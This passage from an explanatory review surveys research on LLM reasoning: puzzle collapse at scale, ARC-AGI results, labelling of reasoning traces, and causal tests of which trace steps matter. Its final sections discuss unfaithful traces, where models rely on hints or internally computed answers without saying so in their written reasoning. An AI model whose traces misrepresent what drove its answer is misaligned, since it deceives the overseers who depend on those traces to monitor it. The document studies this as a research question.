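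*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) reports similar loops. The models made one move at a time through a software tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, and they could see the full history of their moves. Success collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when the models wrote out the whole solution at once. With 8 disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, about 40% of the time it repeated a continuation it had already tried.

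Slips are a weaker explanation here, because the tool kept track of the disks and a bad move didn't end the game. But only Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the tool. The reasoning models only wrote out complete solutions, so the loops are at most indirect evidence about them. Su and colleagues also ran each test only once.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports an error-free run on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the work divided even more finely. Each call to a model produced one move and the resulting position, and the system discarded suspect answers before counting votes. Dividing the work evidently helps much more when the system also corrects individual moves.

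### Whether newer models still collapse

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects Apple's results altogether. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He gave no figures. He said it would be interesting to revisit the puzzles, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of them on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

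Tests of slightly older models show progress but don't settle his claim. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed between levels 1 and 3 on the harder kinds. GPT-5 Pro remained reliable up to level 5 or 6 on most kinds, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did nearly as well, but both eventually collapsed as difficulty rose. The models got furthest on puzzles with a regular recursive structure, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and failed earlier on Checker Jumping and on colouring the points of a network under constraints.

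Another experiment, in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), found almost no collapse on long chains of simple deductions. Models had to combine statements of equivalence, for example concluding from A = B and B = C that A = C. GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gave wrong answers about 1% of the time at the largest problem size tested. The May 2025 version of R1 also had an error rate below 1%, though it rose as the chains got longer. This pattern fits a reliable procedure with occasional slips.

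The nearest published test of Bubeck's claim provides evidence against it, though on a different task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models, Sol and Opus, on unfamiliar problems of adjustable depth. Sol is presumably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at depth 127. At depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. When models could write and run code, they solved 44 of 50 deep problems. A fault specific to older models would not explain the failures without tools, although the task may be difficult for reasons that don't apply to Apple's puzzles.

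Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose. They compare a model that runs code with a student who uses software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test understanding. Excluding tools is reasonable if the question is what the model can do by itself, but for a user who wants the puzzle solved, a correct program is a better answer than a thousand written moves.

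Kambhampati takes a position between Apple's and Bubeck's. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed the models' "inference horizon", the limit of their training and of their ability to follow steps, and that newer models appear to have extended it. On this view, models could score much higher without having learned a general algorithm, so the view is hard to refute with scores alone.

### The rule behind a right answer

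A correct answer may come from a rule that only happens to fit the puzzle. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including Melanie Mitchell, looked for such rules using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The set is related to ARC-AGI-1, a well-known benchmark of abstract reasoning, but is simpler.

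In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. The researchers sorted the models' rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

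One puzzle showed a row of colours and asked for the one in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them by their number codes and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because the middle colour happened to have the second-smallest code among those values.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
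| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| Humans | 73% | About 7% |

The models' figures are for medium reasoning effort with programming tools. o3 scored slightly higher than the human participants, but its rules missed the intended idea about four times as often as theirs did.

The comparison with humans is imperfect. People saw pictures without the number codes, and might have found some of the same shortcuts in a table of numbers. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct answers. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used to produce the grid, although the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. When they repeated 48 tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only slightly more than half of the eligible cases. The figures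 therefore describe general tendencies, and a model may solve the same puzzle differently on different attempts.

The opposite problem appeared when the puzzles were shown as pictures. With tools, o3 produced the correct grid in only 29.2% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. In some cases, then, it could describe the rule but not apply it, much as other models could write the program for the Tower of Hanoi but not list its moves. Counting only correct grids can therefore make a model's grasp of a rule look better or worse than it is.

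Testing a model on more grids can expose a partial rule without anyone reading it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. In about 70% of the tasks, then, it solved some grids but failed others that followed the same rule.

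This is hard to reconcile with a sound rule applied without error, but it doesn't show whether the rule or its application was at fault. A model with a partial rule would fail on the grids the rule doesn't cover, but a model with the right rule could also misplace a cell. Qwen must also have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, because if every grid had an independent 63% chance of being solved, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of tasks.

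### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 is no longer very useful for ranking the strongest models. An early version of o3 scored 88% on it in 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The foundation's newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, at least two people without special training solved each of the benchmark's 135 environments.

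Leading models at first failed almost completely: the foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports a best score of 0.50% at the release in March 2026, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two later models went wrong. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory of a game and act on it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The chained-heuristics account would predict this matching of a new game to familiar ones. But GPT-5.5 had the right idea, and its failure to build on it looks more like poor orchestration.

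Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses OpenAI-designed features to manage the model's context, the text available to it at each step. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

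The same model produced both scores, so the 37-point gap can't come from a difference in what Astra learned in training. The gap most likely arose because the standard harness made it harder for Astra to keep and use what it had found out earlier in a game. If so, Astra could already take most of the necessary steps, and better context management let it connect them. But the software then did part of what a general procedure has to do, such as keeping track of past results. The 99.9% is therefore a score for the model and the software together, and the 62.7% may understate what the model can do with suitable support.

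It is unclear how Astra's score rose to 62.7%. Humans need no special training for these games, but OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar ones after the benchmark appeared. That training could have taught it a general way to explore unfamiliar rules, or enough game ideas to cover most of the test.

### Why scores don't identify the mechanism

A collapse on larger puzzles is compatible with all three accounts, since a model with a general procedure may still make too many errors or stop using the procedure when the problem looks long. Shuffling the disks, as *A model of errors in transformers* does, is more informative than making the tower larger because it changes the puzzle's form but not its length. Accuracy held up on short puzzles and collapsed on long ones, much as it did without shuffling, so the models' success can't have depended only on memorized lists of moves.

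Success is equally ambiguous. A model could list all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks by following the simple rule about the smallest disk without making a mistake. That rule works for a tower of any height, but not for River Crossing or any other puzzle in Apple's set. The model might have worked out the rule itself or copied it from one of the many web pages that explain it.

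## What long reasoning traces contain

A reasoning trace records what a model wrote while working on a puzzle, which a score leaves out. Several research groups have labelled the steps in thousands of traces to find out which kinds of steps models use, in what order, and how traces that end in right answers differ from the rest.

Suppose a teacher needs 5 pencils for each of 26 pupils, and a shop sells pencils in packs of 12. A reasoning model asked how many packs the teacher should buy might write something like this invented trace.

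| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The teacher needs 5 pencils for each of 26 pupils, and a pack holds 12. | Restating |
| I'll work out the number of pencils first and then divide by 12. | Planning |
| 5 × 26 = 120. | Deducing |
| 120 ÷ 12 = 10, so the teacher needs 10 packs. | Deducing |
| Wait, 5 × 20 is 100 and 5 × 6 is 30, which makes 130. | Checking |
| So 120 was wrong, and I have to redo the division. | Backtracking |
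| 130 ÷ 12 is a little less than 11, so the teacher needs 11 packs. | Deducing |

The labels describe each sentence's role in the text. The third sentence counts as a deduction although it is wrong, and a fifth sentence that wrongly confirmed 120 would still count as a check.

### Stages and repetition in DeepSeek-R1

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read R1's traces by hand and found that they usually go through four stages. R1 first states what it must find. It then breaks the problem into parts and works through them to a first answer. Next, it reconsiders this answer, often several times, in passages that begin with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it commits to an answer. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label these stages in 400 traces and inspected its labels. The traces came from mathematics problems, questions with misleading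 background text, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests.

R1 took about as long to state the problem in all four groups. The traces differed in length mainly because R1 reconsidered its answers more in some groups than in others. Its first pass through a problem was usually the longest. Later passes mostly got shorter, except for occasional long ones in which R1 tried a new approach.

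Many of the short passes added nothing new. In one problem, R1 had to count the ways 8 people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. It first treated the three as a block and multiplied 120 arrangements around the table by 6 orders within the block to get 720, the correct answer. It then fixed Pierre's seat and got 2 × 120 = 240, which counts only the seatings where Pierre is between the other two. In its 13th pass, R1 got 240 again and still hadn't decided which answer was right. In its 20th pass, it got 480, which happens to be the number of seatings with Pierre at one end of the trio, but it didn't add this to the 240 to get 720.

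Marjanović and colleagues call these returns to the same idea rumination. They measured it by how often R1 repeated five-word sequences, and found more repetition on harder mathematics problems. R1 also wrote that it was confident in a result and then went back to the same assumption, so its stated confidence poorly predicted what it did next. Repeating an argument is a weak check because any mistake in it is repeated too.

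These stages resemble textbook descriptions of how people solve problems, but R1 may not have found them by trial and error. DeepSeek filtered some of the traces that R1 learned to imitate, and human annotators corrected some. Among other models with strong scores, Alibaba's Qwen3 goes through the same stages as R1, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b writes much shorter traces without the repeated reconsideration.

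### From text to trees and graphs

When a trace returns to an earlier step, a list of stages doesn't show which one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, therefore built LCoT2Tree, a program that turns a trace into a tree. The language model DeepSeek-V3 first summarises the trace as a short list of steps. The program cuts the text wherever words like "Wait" signal a change of direction, and DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to one or more steps on the list and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. If a piece belongs to a later step than the previous piece, the program attaches it below that piece. Otherwise, the program starts a new branch higher up the tree.

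The pencil problem has two steps, counting the pencils and dividing by 12. The first attempt at both steps forms one branch. The sentence that begins with "Wait" returns to counting, so it starts a second branch, and the new division goes below it.

To test whether the tree's shape predicts success, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses from each model on each of four benchmarks. They trained one classifier to predict correctness from a trace's length and another from the tree. These are the shares of R1's responses that each classifier classified correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

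| Benchmark | Length only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.9% | 80.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 63.0% | 75.9% |

Adding the tree improved prediction by 13 points on the exam that mixes many subjects, where length was a poor predictor, but did not help in programming, where length was already a good one. Jiang and colleagues link wrong answers to trees with too many branches. But hard questions probably lead to both more branches and more mistakes, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising hard questions rather than flaws in the reasoning.

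*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels small pieces of each trace, sometimes only part of a sentence, and links each piece to the earlier ones it uses, checks or contradicts. The study covered 1,260 traces from three reasoning models and two ordinary models. The structure depended more on the subject than on the model. In competition mathematics, one deduction typically led to another. In science, models more often supported a conclusion by reaching it a second time. When a model had to take a side in a debate, it moved from one planned point to the next.

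The reasoning models also resembled one another more than the ordinary models did. Lee and colleagues compared how often each model used each kind of link, with a measure that is zero for identical patterns. The difference was 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between their reasoning-trained counterparts, QwQ-32B and R1. Reinforcement learning may produce the same patterns in different models. The developers could also have trained on similar traces, since traces from one model often end up in another's training data.

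Lee and colleagues count gpt-oss-120b among the similar models, while Marjanović and colleagues found its traces very different from R1's. Both findings can be true because Lee and colleagues counted small links between neighbouring ideas, and Marjanović and colleagues looked at long passages. A model can use the same kinds of step as R1 without repeatedly going over the whole problem.

### How reliable the labels are

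In all these studies, a language model assigned most of the labels. Lee and colleagues tested their labels most carefully. Pairs of people independently labelled 31 traces and agreed closely, scoring 0.89 for the kind of step and 0.92 for the links, where 1 is perfect agreement. Google's Gemini models labelled the same traces and scored 0.87 for steps but only 0.65 for links, on a scale that penalises both missed and false labels. People then corrected 30 of the automatic annotations, which scored 0.91 for steps and 0.87 for links against the corrected versions. This second test is easier, because people editing a label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

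The human labellers disagreed most often about where deduction ends. For example, when a sentence stated that the midpoint formula could give the coordinates of a point, one labeller called it reasoning and the other called it planning. Such errors probably don't undermine broad claims about R1's stages, but they may make small differences in how often models backtrack unreliable.

### Trace length and right answers

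R1's accuracy tends to rise with the length of its trace and then fall. Marjanović and colleagues generated 50 traces for each problem on the 2024 AIME and sorted them by length. On many of the problems, medium-length traces were the most accurate. In multiplication, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always failed above 12 digits, whatever the length of the trace. Accuracy rose and then fell with trace length only for numbers of 7 to 12 digits.

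In *Don't Overthink it*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) compared traces for the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result. They generated 20 answers per question with four reasoning models and left out traces that never finished. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
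| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest traces did much worse than random ones in every model. It is less certain that the shortest traces did better than random ones. The three competitions have 90 questions in total, so R1's 5-point gain amounts to about five questions. On the GPQA science exam, R1's shortest traces were no better than random ones.

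Short traces may be right more often because a model that finds a good approach early also finishes early, while one that has taken a wrong turn keeps writing. Stopping the second model sooner wouldn't help it find a better approach. Marjanović and colleagues found traces in which R1 took a wrong turn and kept writing, and others in which it reached the right answer, wrongly rejected it while checking, and gave a different one. Stopping earlier would have helped only in the second kind of trace.

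A user can still benefit from the pattern without knowing its cause. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel, stopped the rest once three had finished, and took a vote among those three. This was usually more accurate than letting every attempt finish and voting among them all, and it used less compute. The method only compares attempts at the same question, so it doesn't imply that harder questions need less thought. The models still needed longer traces for those.

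### Early repairs and late bursts

Wrong answers may take longer because the model repeatedly backtracks. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examines when this happens in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, labelled every line and scored how strongly that line went back on earlier work. Mild rechecking was nearly universal. The table covers moderately strong backtracks (scores of at least 50 or 60 out of 100) on the 2024 exam. Backtracks within 500 words of each other count as one burst.

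| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Typical position of the first one | About word 2,500 | About word 3,500 |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth of the trace backtracks | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |
| Bursts of two or more per trace | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 |

Most successful traces contained a real change of approach, and it came earlier than in failed traces. Failed traces kept backtracking in clusters until near the end. The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and benchmark.

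Comparing traces at the same fraction of their length rules out length as the reason wrong traces have more backtracks, but not difficulty, because most wrong traces come from the harder problems. A model usually stops once it has settled on an answer, so successful traces would probably end calmly even if backtracking had no effect on success. The bursts of backtracking are more useful as a warning sign. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used them to stop doubtful traces early, and at limits of 2,000 to 8,000 words this worked better than stopping by length alone.

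Lee and colleagues' graphs help explain why early corrections are associated with correct answers. Models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and finished answers about 6 times. When a model corrected an intermediate step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one and much more likely to feed into a correct answer. Most wrong steps in reasoning models' traces never fed into the final answer. By contrast, earlier studies cited by Lee and colleagues found that checks on a finished answer mostly repeat it, whether or not it is right.

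### Teaching the moves

If these moves help, teaching them to a model that lacks them should make its later training more effective. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) by studying four behaviours: verifying a result, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining, which means working from the desired result towards the starting point. In a puzzle where the target is 24, for example, a model might notice that 8 × 3 = 24 and then try to make an 8. How much a model improved with reinforcement learning depended largely on how strongly it tended to use these behaviours beforehand. After a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of them, a model that had lacked the behaviours made large gains from reinforcement learning.

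Examples that showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked about as well as examples that ended in right ones. From the examples, the model evidently needed only the habit of trying, checking and starting again, and reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts in which the habit led to a right answer. This fits the orchestration account well, although the model must already have been able to do the individual calculations. In a harder subject, wrong examples might also teach false steps that would be hard to remove with reinforcement learning.

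RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, tried something similar with correct solutions that the model wrote itself. They prompted a small Llama model to solve school-level problems with various methods from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, then fine-tuned it on up to 64 solutions per problem. The fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy on single attempts. But after reinforcement learning, it solved more competition problems within 64 attempts than a model given reinforcement learning alone, scoring 5.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME. It also improved on programming and on questions about stories. The base model could already write every solution it trained on, at least when prompted, so the benefit came from making more of its own approaches available to reinforcement learning.

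More exploration in a reasoning trace isn't always better. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only the traces with correct answers. They then trained copies of four base models on either R1's traces or gpt-oss-120b's. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

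| Base model | Imitating R1 | Imitating gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students predicted R1's text more easily than gpt-oss's during training but learned less from it. Training them longer and allowing longer answers didn't close the gap. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how the traces are structured. R1 often starts on an alternative without taking it far, while gpt-oss follows one line of deduction to the end, and the students learned to reason like the model that wrote their traces. Deleting random steps from the training traces badly reduced the performance of students trained on gpt-oss but made little difference to those trained on R1, so many of R1's steps were evidently dispensable.

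The two teachers differ in many other ways, including vocabulary and length. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only R1's traces. When Li and colleagues removed the traces with the most branching, students improved by an average of 3.6 points, even though they trained on fewer traces. The filtering probably also removed some of the hardest problems, so it is not certain that less branching caused the improvement. All the benchmarks were in mathematics, so the result shows better generalization only to new problems in that subject.

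Gandhi and colleagues improved a model by adding backtracking, while Li and colleagues improved models by removing traces that branch too much. The results are compatible if a model needs to backtrack enough to escape mistakes, but not so much that it abandons good approaches. Gandhi and colleagues also followed imitation with reinforcement learning, which can weaken habits that don't help, while Li and colleagues trained their student models only by imitation.

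### Comparisons with people

People also take longer over hard problems, so several studies have compared human solving times with the length of models' traces. De Varda and colleagues report in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that trace length predicts how long people take in four areas of reasoning. It predicts both which problems within a task take people longer and which tasks do.

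The match with human effort is weaker for distilled models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34 after distillation, which suggests that imitation teaches a model to produce long traces better than it teaches when they are useful. Telling a model to put in more or less effort didn't change how well it matched people.

People and models differ most on problems they get wrong. People spend less time on these problems, whereas models write more, according to *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). Marjanović and colleagues observed that R1 wrote longer traces for sentences that are hard to parse than for easy ones, as the comparison with people would predict, but it also wrote long, looping traces about simple sentences that no human reader would need to think about.

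In reply to several published criticisms, De Varda and colleagues argue that the length of a trace can track human effort even if the trace doesn't faithfully describe the model's reasoning. That is reasonable, but it also limits what the match between length and effort can show. A problem with more parts takes longer for almost anyone who works through it in steps, whether they use a general method or many small tricks.

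Mistakes may be more revealing than time. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the rules behind wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles. They started with a short program for the correct rule and had a language model propose changes to a few of its lines. They kept a changed program only if it exactly reproduced a person's or model's wrong grid. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that turned the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

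The method found programs for 49% of the human errors it was tried on and for 52% to 63% of each model's errors. People and models made similar kinds of mistakes. Their rules were simpler than the correct ones, sometimes fitted only some of the examples, and most often relied on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. The last column shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than those the method produced for correct answers.

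| Model | Accuracy | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% |

The three gpt-oss rows come from the same weights. When the model could reason for longer, it solved nearly three times as many puzzles, and its mistakes came from less simplified rules. Longer reasoning can therefore help overall, even though the longest of several traces for one question is usually the worst.

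The model seems to use a simple rule when it has little time and find a better one when it has more. But the programs only reproduce its final answers, which it may have reached in some other way. The method also searches only near the correct rule and leaves about half of the errors unexplained. Different puzzles were hard for people and for models. Their success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82.

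### What regular structure can show

Reasoning models plan, deduce, check and backtrack in mathematics, science and debate. This fits the general-procedures account and the orchestration account. It could also fit chained heuristics, because finishing a calculation could trigger the word "Wait" in any subject without the model assessing whether a check is needed.

A better way to tell general procedures from learned heuristics is to see whether the model checks its work where checks are needed. The evidence is mixed. Corrections made during the work usually improve it, so at least some checks respond to real errors. But on a school problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, R1 got the correct answer of 3 and then repeatedly rechecked the meaning of "half that much". This suggests that the model has weak control over when it uses steps it can carry out well.

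Weak control over checking may result partly from the reward. If a model is rewarded for right answers and not penalised for length, extra checks don't lower its reward and occasionally correct a wrong answer. Training would then favour too much checking over too little. R1's repetition is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't learn to check at better times.

Labels for kinds of sentence are also too coarse to identify a method. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' counts of strategies, they don't separate an exhaustive search from a binary search. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with measurements made by the method of *Thought Anchors* and found that the links a reader sees between steps don't reliably match the influence of one step on another inside the model. A model like gpt-oss-120b, whose traces contain few visible checks, may also check some of its results without writing the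 checks down.

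## Which steps in a trace affect the answer

A reasoning model may compute its answer inside the network before it finishes the trace. The rest of the trace can then look like convincing working, even though it follows from the answer instead of leading to it. RLVR doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the final answer whether or not the trace describes how the model got there. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces at all.

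To find out whether a sentence in a trace affects the answer, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Labeling the sentence "checking" or "deducing" isn't enough, because such labels describe only how it reads.

### Resampling from one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They chose ten problems from the MATH collection that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

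The simplest test is to stop the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. By this measure, calculations matter most. But the test undervalues early decisions, because a sentence that chooses a method can determine the answer long before the model is able to state it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model carry on writing:

1. They kept the trace up to and including the sentence, and had the model finish it 100 times.
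2. They cut the trace just before the sentence and had the model write a new sentence and finish from there, again 100 times.
3. From the second group, they dropped the attempts in which the new sentence meant nearly the same as the old one.
4. They compared the final answers in the two groups.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four digits. Counting four digits for all five 6s gives 20. The model was on track to answer 20 until its 13th sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first.

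Suppose that, with this sentence in place, 90 of 100 attempts end in 19 and 10 end in 20. Without it, the model writes an equivalent sentence in 40 attempts, and these reveal nothing about what happens when the idea is missing. The other 60 attempts split evenly between 19 and 20. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51

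A sentence that made no difference would score zero. If the 40 equivalent attempts were kept and 36 of them ended in 19, the score would fall to about 0.21, which is why the third step matters. These figures are invented. In the real trace, accuracy fell from the 6th sentence to the 12th and then rose sharply at the 13th. Forcing an immediate answer does not reveal this change, because the 13th sentence only begins the conversion.

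Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked influenced the answer most. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations influenced it less, although they made up more than half of all sentences. A smaller Llama model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern.

This is what the orchestration account predicts for deleted steps, but the method also tends to give decisions higher scores. If someone removes the line "5 × 26 = 130", the model will usually write it again. A low score then means only that the line doesn't have to appear at that exact point, and later steps may still depend on the 130. The estimates for such lines are also less reliable, because few attempts replace them with something different.

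The ranking also depends on the task. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to logic problems with false premises. Recalled facts and expressions of doubt mattered most in these problems, apparently because the models kept retrieving facts that contradicted the premises. When a prompt required an acknowledgement of the contradiction first, plans and calculations mattered most instead.

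Bogdan and colleagues also measured how one sentence changes the probability of later sentences. In one trace, the model counted how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book and got 89. It then wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised the probability of several later checks by about 25 to 32 percentage points, but the model still gave a wrong answer because it had missed one of the 4s in the units place. The correct answer is 90.

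### Altering the numbers in a step

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate that far fewer steps matter. They tested eleven open models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion weights. They changed the numbers in a step by up to 3 in either direction, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. They then made the model answer straight after that step and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer changed.

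They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also altered. The step's "True-Thinking Score" is the average size of the two changes.

The second test is for steps that repeat earlier work. For example, a model solving a problem about buying pencils in packs of 12 might correctly write that it needs 130 pencils, then check this by adding 100 and 30. Changing the check's result to 133 may lower the model's confidence in 11 packs only from 98% to 97%, because the first calculation is still there. But if the first calculation is wrong, confidence in 11 packs may be 70% with the correct check and 20% with the altered one. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50) ÷ 2, or about 0.26. With the first test alone, the check would have looked useless.

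Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has little effect on the answer. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces scored 0.005 or less for effect on the answer, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps.

Removing low-scoring steps also reduced accuracy the least. When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and gave the rest back to the model, it kept most of its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own shortened traces, and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. The paper reports a 66% reduction in length, but by its own figures the length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third.

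Even if the answer stays the same after such cuts, the removed lines may have been necessary when the model wrote them. Once a model has found an intermediate result and repeated it a few lines later, it can reach the answer without the lines that led to that result.

The score also has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in forced answers. Early in a trace, the model may still be unable to answer after writing a plan, so neither a good plan nor a bad one affects its confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which we would expect if the method undervalues early plans. The 30% to 60% is therefore better read as the share of steps that hardly affect an immediate answer than as the share the model could have skipped.

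The cases where the model ignored a correct check are more informative. In these cases, the earlier steps contained altered numbers, and the model gave the wrong answer even though the check after them was correct. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity while it processed the check, and the model then gave the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. The model could evidently use the check but hadn't done so, which looks like a failure of orchestration.

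### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace can also omit something that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers can add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the trace mentions the hint. Zhao and colleagues cite one such 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that models may rely on hints without mentioning them.

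Leaving out something that affected the answer is a different fault from including steps that had no effect. A trace might omit a hint in the prompt that affected the answer, even if every sentence in the trace affected it too. Altering the written steps would not reveal the hint's effect.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Semantics* whether a trace has to be about the problem at all. They trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore. A* repeatedly takes the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left, then adds that square's free neighbours to the list. Because these rules are exact, a program could check every line the models wrote.

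One group of models learned from mazes paired with their own A* search traces and correct paths. A second group learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with a different maze's trace. A third group learned from correct paths without traces.

Some training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which leaves only one route between any two points. Others were grids with randomly placed walls, where a path can loop. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. It includes caves carved by a random walk, a type of maze no model had trained on.

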